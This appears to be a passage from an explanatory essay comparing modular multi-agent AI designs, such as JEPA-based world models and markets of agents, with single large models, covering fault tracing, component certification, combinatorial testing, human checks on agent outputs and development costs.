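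Engineers could make faults traceable by forcing all information through a readable interface, but this would lose details such as the angle of the wheels, and performance would suffer, as Ngo predicted. With thousands of agents, it may be unclear who is responsible even when the messages are readable, because each agent may have contributed a little to the failure. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

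### Certifying and replacing parts

Drexler hoped that engineers could test a component once and then use it in many products. *RoboJEPA* (2026) shows that this can work with learned parts. It keeps the encoder from V-JEPA frozen and trains a new predictor on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations. Because the encoder doesn't change, its vectors keep their meaning and earlier tests of it remain valid.

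H-JEPA lacks this advantage because its levels are trained jointly, so replacing one encoder would probably mean retraining and retesting the levels above it. LeCun's modules have distinct names and roles, but whether anyone could certify them separately depends on how they were trained.

Certifying each agent does not certify the system they form, because tests of individual agents don't cover combinations of them. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring groups of agents for general ability as well as checking single agents, without putting companies that follow the rules at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues would also keep markets of agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check outputs before they take effect. These checks would bring back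 the delays that Branwen expects competition to remove.

A single model is simpler in that there is only one thing to test. But retraining it to fix one ability may change others, so developers need to retest everything it does after each update. A fault in the model can also affect every product that uses it.

### Who can afford to build it

A single leading model requires a very large training budget, which favours a few companies. Smaller developers can contribute a part by building services, agents or small world models. LeWorldModel has 15 million weights, and Maes and colleagues trained it on one graphics processor in a few hours. But it handles simple simulated tasks, while V-JEPA 2 needed a million hours of video to control a robot arm.

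Many specialised agents are adapted from a large general model. Their developers can afford to build them because another company paid for the model, but they depend on that company's prices and updates. A market with thousands of agents may therefore depend on a handful of models, and a weakness in one model could appear in hundreds of agents at once.
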